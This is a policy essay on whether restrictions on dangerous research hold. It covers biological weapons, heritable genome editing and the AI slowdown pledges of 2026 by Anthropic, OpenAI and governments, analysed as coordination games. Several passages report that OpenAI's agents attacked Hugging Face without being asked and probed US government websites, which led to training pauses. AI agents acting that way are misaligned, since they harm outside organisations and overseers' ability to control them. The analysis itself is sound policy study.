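In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions publicly in 1980 but could not prove them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally acknowledged in 1992 that the military was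 responsible for the outbreak. A 1994 study in *Science* by the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

Better detection alone might not have deterred the Soviet Union. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because his government saw little military need for them alongside nuclear weapons. The United States didn't resume its programme when it later suspected a Soviet breach. In the payoff table, the American S was above R, so the Soviet Union had no reason to fear a race in biological weapons. Deterring a breach would have taken some other penalty.

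Soviet officials' beliefs about the United States are less clear. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated to America in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. In a 2000 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that the United States had encouraged this belief when the FBI used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. If Garthoff is right, a deception meant to waste Soviet resources may have strengthened the case for breaking the treaty.

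This evidence shows that some participants sincerely expected the Americans to cheat, but not that the Soviet leadership would have complied if it had trusted them. Inspections of American laboratories could have removed the reason for the breach if the two sides were in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the Americans had disarmed would have made a secret arsenal more valuable. Alibek visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and concluded that the programme had ended. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that said the opposite. This suggests that the belief was useful to some officials whether or not they held it, though the evidence is one defector's testimony about the last weeks of the Soviet Union.

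### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists developed the editing tool CRISPR. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create children until the safety questions had been resolved and there was broad agreement in society about the proposed use. They did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious conditions under strict oversight. A scientist looking for permission could read this as a loosening of the 2015 restriction.

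He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used CRISPR on embryos to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child in 2019. The news came out on 25 November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong.

Several scientists had known something of He Jiankui's plan. Matthew Porteus of Stanford said he tried to dissuade He Jiankui when told of the plan early in 2018. Emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned in April of a pregnancy. Mello objected in his reply but did not raise a public alarm. These scientists had no obvious body to report to and may not have known who else had been told. Several people can therefore know of a breach for months without it becoming common knowledge. Once this breach became common knowledge, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned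 the work within about a day.

He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China's guidelines had prohibited editing human embryos for reproduction since 2003, but no law set a specific criminal penalty for it until 2021. The punishment may deter others, but He Jiankui seems not to have expected it, since he had hired a publicist and recorded videos to present the births of the gene-edited babies as a medical advance.

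The contrast with recombinant DNA is due largely to the number of laboratories able to do the work. If 1,000 laboratories could edit an embryo, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them complied would be only 37%. With 20 laboratories, it would be 98%. He Jiankui also didn't depend on one foreign funder or on a few colleagues for his materials.

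Still, a single breach did not start a race, although in many of the models it would have. In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russian health officials called this premature. Most scientists had held back because they thought the procedure was unsafe or wrong, whether or not others held back, and the births from He Jiankui's experiment gave them no reason to change their minds. A model in which S is well below R fits rival weapons programmes better than it fits these scientists.

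### A biased sample

People remember these four cases because each was a dramatic success or failure. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two occasions, including the recombinant DNA pause, when scientists called for a halt to their own research until they could meet to discuss it. It also lists several other possible cases. An appeal that nobody answered would probably not appear on such a list.

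Restrictions also hold easily when nobody wants to do what they forbid. Suppose 70 of 100 restrictions cover things nobody wants to do, and all 70 hold, while only 10 of the other 30 do. The overall success rate is 80%, but the rate for restrictions that someone is tempted to break is 33%. For years, germ line gene therapy, an earlier name for heritable editing, was something nobody was tempted to do. Cook-Deegan recalls that in the 1980s nobody could do it safely or reliably, and there seemed little to lose by banning it. The restriction faced its real test when CRISPR made such editing feasible. The American government placed little value on the biological weapons it renounced, and the availability of substitutes may explain some of the Montreal Protocol's success. Schelling's example of gas is also weaker evidence that restrictions work if the generals expected little advantage from using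 it.

Secret breaches can make a failed restriction look successful. A historian writing in 1978 could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success because breaches of it were still secret. Whether a restriction held also depends on what it was meant to limit. From 1980, the US government in effect stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation, because it had let the board that had to review such projects lapse. This limited federal spending but did not stop the research. Cook-Deegan reports that the work continued in private clinics, where the government could neither control nor monitor it.

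The share of famous moratoria that held is a poor guide to whether the next one will hold. Comparisons within a single case are more informative because more of the circumstances stay the same. When Paul Berg privately held back from a recombinant DNA experiment, other researchers were still free to proceed, but the public letter calling for a pause stopped them within months. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain couldn't sustain a ban on all nuclear tests, but they kept to one that covered only the tests they could reliably detect. The Biological Weapons Convention bound the United States and the Soviet Union to identical terms, and the Soviet Union, which still wanted the weapons, broke them.

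## What pledges to slow frontier AI have established

In 1974, the biologists who called for a pause in their field promised to observe it themselves. In 2026, many leaders of AI development also called for it to slow down, but most of their statements committed them to much less. The table lists the main statements in order.

| Statement | Who promised what | On what condition | What outsiders can check | What a breach would cost |
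|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davos remarks, January | Nobody promised anything | Everyone else pauses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody promised anything | None | Who signed | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, to let outside evaluators work inside the company | None | Whether the evaluators have access | Reputation |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | OpenAI, not to resume without more safeguards | OpenAI's own judgement | Very little | Reputation |
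| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies, to adopt controls and audits | None | Whether they hire auditors | Reputation, and perhaps a new law |
| Anthropic's training delay, 30 November | Anthropic, to wait until at least January | Anthropic's own judgement | Nothing without inside access | Reputation, recruits and perhaps lawsuits |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 30 November | Anthropic, to keep new frontier models out of capabilities research for 14 days | None, but it is an experiment | Nothing without inside access | Little, since Anthropic can end the experiment |
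| OpenAI's proposed limits, 30 November | Nobody yet | Other developers agree | Nothing until the limits have numbers | Nothing |

### Wishes and requests

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both said that they would prefer a pause if everyone paused. Because they spoke in public, it became common knowledge that each claims to prefer a joint pause to a race. Even if both were sincere, their statements don't show that either would prefer a joint pause to pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped.

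In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. As Stan notes, the signatories ask for the option to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now.

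John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Before July, a worried researcher at Google could not be sure how many people at OpenAI shared the worry, or whether they knew that people at Google did. Now anyone can read the list of signatories and knows that everyone else can too. But this common knowledge is modest, because developers can all accept that they may one day need a way to coordinate and still expect each other to race until one exists.

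The statement also describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. A company that reads this learns that its rivals also put S, the payoff from complying alone, below R, so it has less reason to expect any of them to go first.

### Evaluators, a pause and an accord

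Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) contained the first commitment. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up AI progress since the summer. The other was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models behave as intended.

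The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs a third developer, SpaceXAI, also agreed that AI development needed to slow down. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Hassabis's support as more cautious.

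This exchange was more useful for coordination than the earlier statements. One company made a specific public promise, and its main rival publicly matched it within days. Outsiders can also find out whether the companies keep it, because evaluators who lost their access could say so. Amodei regards such access as the key to verifying any later promise about pace, and by November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The chief executives' agreement on pace was much vaguer. They all said development should slow down, but did not agree on how much, from when or by what measure. Each company could therefore believe it was complying while its rivals thought it was racing.

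Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. His *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) concludes that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. His objection is stronger if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because an evaluator who can only report what a company does will not stop it from racing unless its rivals respond to the report. In an assurance game, an accurate report may be enough to stop it.

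On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months. The first, in July, followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

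OpenAI, one of the leading developers, had therefore stopped alone twice in a year when its own employees were warning that no developer would. It may have had little to lose from a short stop, which would put S close to R for a few weeks, or the incidents may have given it more to lose by continuing. Neither explanation implies that OpenAI would accept a long pause while others raced. Its condition for resuming also concerned only its own safeguards, so a rival could not have prolonged the pause by promising to join it.

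Four days later, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Its terms include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the signatories left open the possibility of putting it into law later (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*). That possibility is a weak threat to any one company, because a new law would apply to all six, whichever of them had misbehaved.

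The signing ceremony was almost ideal for creating common knowledge, with the executives crowded around one table much like the circles in Chwe's account of rituals. But they did not promise restraint. The journalist Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. If anything, the ceremony gave each company more reason to expect the others to press ahead.

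The accord may still help a later restriction by putting auditors in place. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether these deadlines are met, although the auditors may start work before the standards exist.

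### Two announcements on one day

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a statement about slowing down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggested principles for a law on frontier AI and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. No incident had prompted the delay. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to alignment projects.

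Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Three days is less than 1% of the extra year that Amodei hoped for in his September essay.

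Amodei and the forecasters may both be right, because they are measuring different things. If the next model reaches customers six weeks late, Anthropic loses sales and some of its standing against OpenAI, but its researchers can keep finding better methods to use in January. The delay would be decent evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, though it would hardly slow the technology. Investors did not seem to expect much harm to Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's prices are weak evidence.

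The delay had two other weaknesses as a signal to rivals. Amodei announced it after it had begun, so a company that wanted to stop at the same time had no date to aim for. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an announcement can help by supplying a shared date. Rivals also cannot see for themselves that a training run has not started. They would have to rely on Anthropic's word or on the embedded evaluators, and METR's October report on the company shows that Anthropic can withhold much of the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions.

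Anthropic's statements are more credible because lying could hurt the company. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, so it could lose staff if they discovered that a practice was fictitious. Its shares also now trade publicly, so investors could sue over a false statement about its training schedule.

Anthropic has also pledged to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. This is a smaller promise than the training delay, but it has a larger effect because the wait recurs with every new model. Lifland estimates that if it applied throughout a period of rapid acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially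 of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Under generous assumptions, Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He likens the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from dangerous AI, in which case the waits would add up to at most 84 days. The promise is also hard to break, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it could stop waiting without breaking the promise.

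In the other announcement that day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They think every leading developer should be willing to make that commitment.

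Taken at face value, this is a strong claim about payoffs. A developer that considers the loss of human control worse than never having superintelligence should rank C above T if winning the race would cause that loss. But OpenAI did not say that winning would cause it, and in the same statement OpenAI called continuing to build smarter AI imperative. It suggested perplexity as a measure, as Pachocki had a week earlier. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but the principles do not limit anyone today.

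Both companies called for restraint on the same day, but one suggested waiting periods between models and the other suggested ceilings on capability. A developer that wanted to join them would still have had to guess which rule the others would follow.

### Talks between rivals

Competition law makes it harder for the companies to settle on one rule, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown can be hard to distinguish from a cartel. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are legally challenging and will need government support. But Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

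The two positions are compatible. A company can pause its own training, admit evaluators or publish its safety tests without asking anyone's permission. It takes a greater legal risk if it promises a competitor to hold back a model in return for the same promise, although such conditional promises are the kind that protect a company from stopping alone. This risk may partly explain why the pledges of 2026 took the form of essays. A government could remove it by setting the limit itself or by exempting a specific agreement.

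### Developers and governments outside the pledges

None of the commitments in the table comes from a Chinese developer. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a restriction is worth observing only when everyone complies, the lack of a Chinese commitment is enough to make it fail. An American company that needs to be 67% sure of universal compliance, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese developers will comply, should race even if it is certain that its American rivals will comply.

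A shorter slowdown need not depend on China, because American companies with a six-month lead could spend three months of it on safety and still be ahead. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so will probably require an international agreement. He reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. They disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, which no pledge can settle.

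The American and Chinese governments have said less about pace than the companies have. Condon reports that Trump agreed, at a September meeting with Chinese president Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The United States also set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead. That statement was also public, and it gave Chinese developers a reason to expect their American rivals to race.

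The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

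Trump and Xi presumably know what they said to each other, but the officials, generals and companies who would have to act on it have only two different summaries. They cannot tell whether their counterparts have received the same instructions. A joint text would help even if it had no legal force, because each side could see the other accept the same words. Without a joint text, either government can later deny that a particular act was a breach. Neither of the published phrases covers how fast a country may develop AI.

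### Whether the leaders could simply agree

In April, before most of these statements, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned the common belief that coordination is extremely hard. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and that they are unusually powerful, wealthy and capable. She expects that if they talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, they could win over the other people they needed and work out how to police it. Those people include the leader of China, and Grace asks what the obstacle is there and whether he is really beyond reason or incentives. She suspects the four men are not trying as hard as they could.

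The small number of people is an advantage. In a group of five where each needs to be 67% sure that all the others will comply, each has to be about 90% sure of every other member. That is difficult, but people who can meet and question each other might manage it, whereas a thousand laboratories could not. Events in September also supported part of Grace's argument. One essay prompted most of these leaders to say publicly, within a few days, that they agreed on slowing down.

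Grace's argument is weaker on what AI developers want. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons. One is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a fear of complying alone, and an agreement that China kept would remove it. The others are that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. These make a pause less attractive even if everyone joins it. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in a safe path, but until then more trust in his rivals would not be enough to make him pause. Grace's argument still applies to a slower pace, which he does want.

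The leaders may also have less power than she assumes. A chief executive depends on investors, directors and staff, many of whom joined because the company was winning. A chief executive who gave up that lead might soon be replaced by someone who promised to regain it. If so, an agreement among four people would have to satisfy many others who were not part of the conversation.

Other critics doubt the leaders' sincerity. Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, thinks Amodei's slowdown was designed to fail. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was proposing rules for a race his own company was winning while it prepared to go public. Restraint benefits a leader, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, but it would benefit an honest leader as well as a cynical one, so Amodei's support for a slowdown is weak evidence either way. A company that is behind also gains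 if its rival slows down and it does not, so its support would tell us more if it came with something checkable. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators provides some of that evidence. So does its decision not to go public in 2026 while it continues its safety efforts, although a company may have other reasons to postpone a share sale.

Trump's objection that slowing down would hand the lead to China carries the most political weight. Amodei replied, according to ABC News, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side its deterrent. The comparison works only if each side can verify that the other is obeying the limit, and Amodei ranks a speed limit as harder to agree on than either a ban on using AI to make biological weapons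 or joint testing of models before release.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project would take a larger risk. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, as slowly as it could without losing. If the United States led by 6 to 12 months, three months of negotiation would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. China could also prolong the talks to catch up, so the American government would need to decide in advance how much of its lead it was willing to lose.
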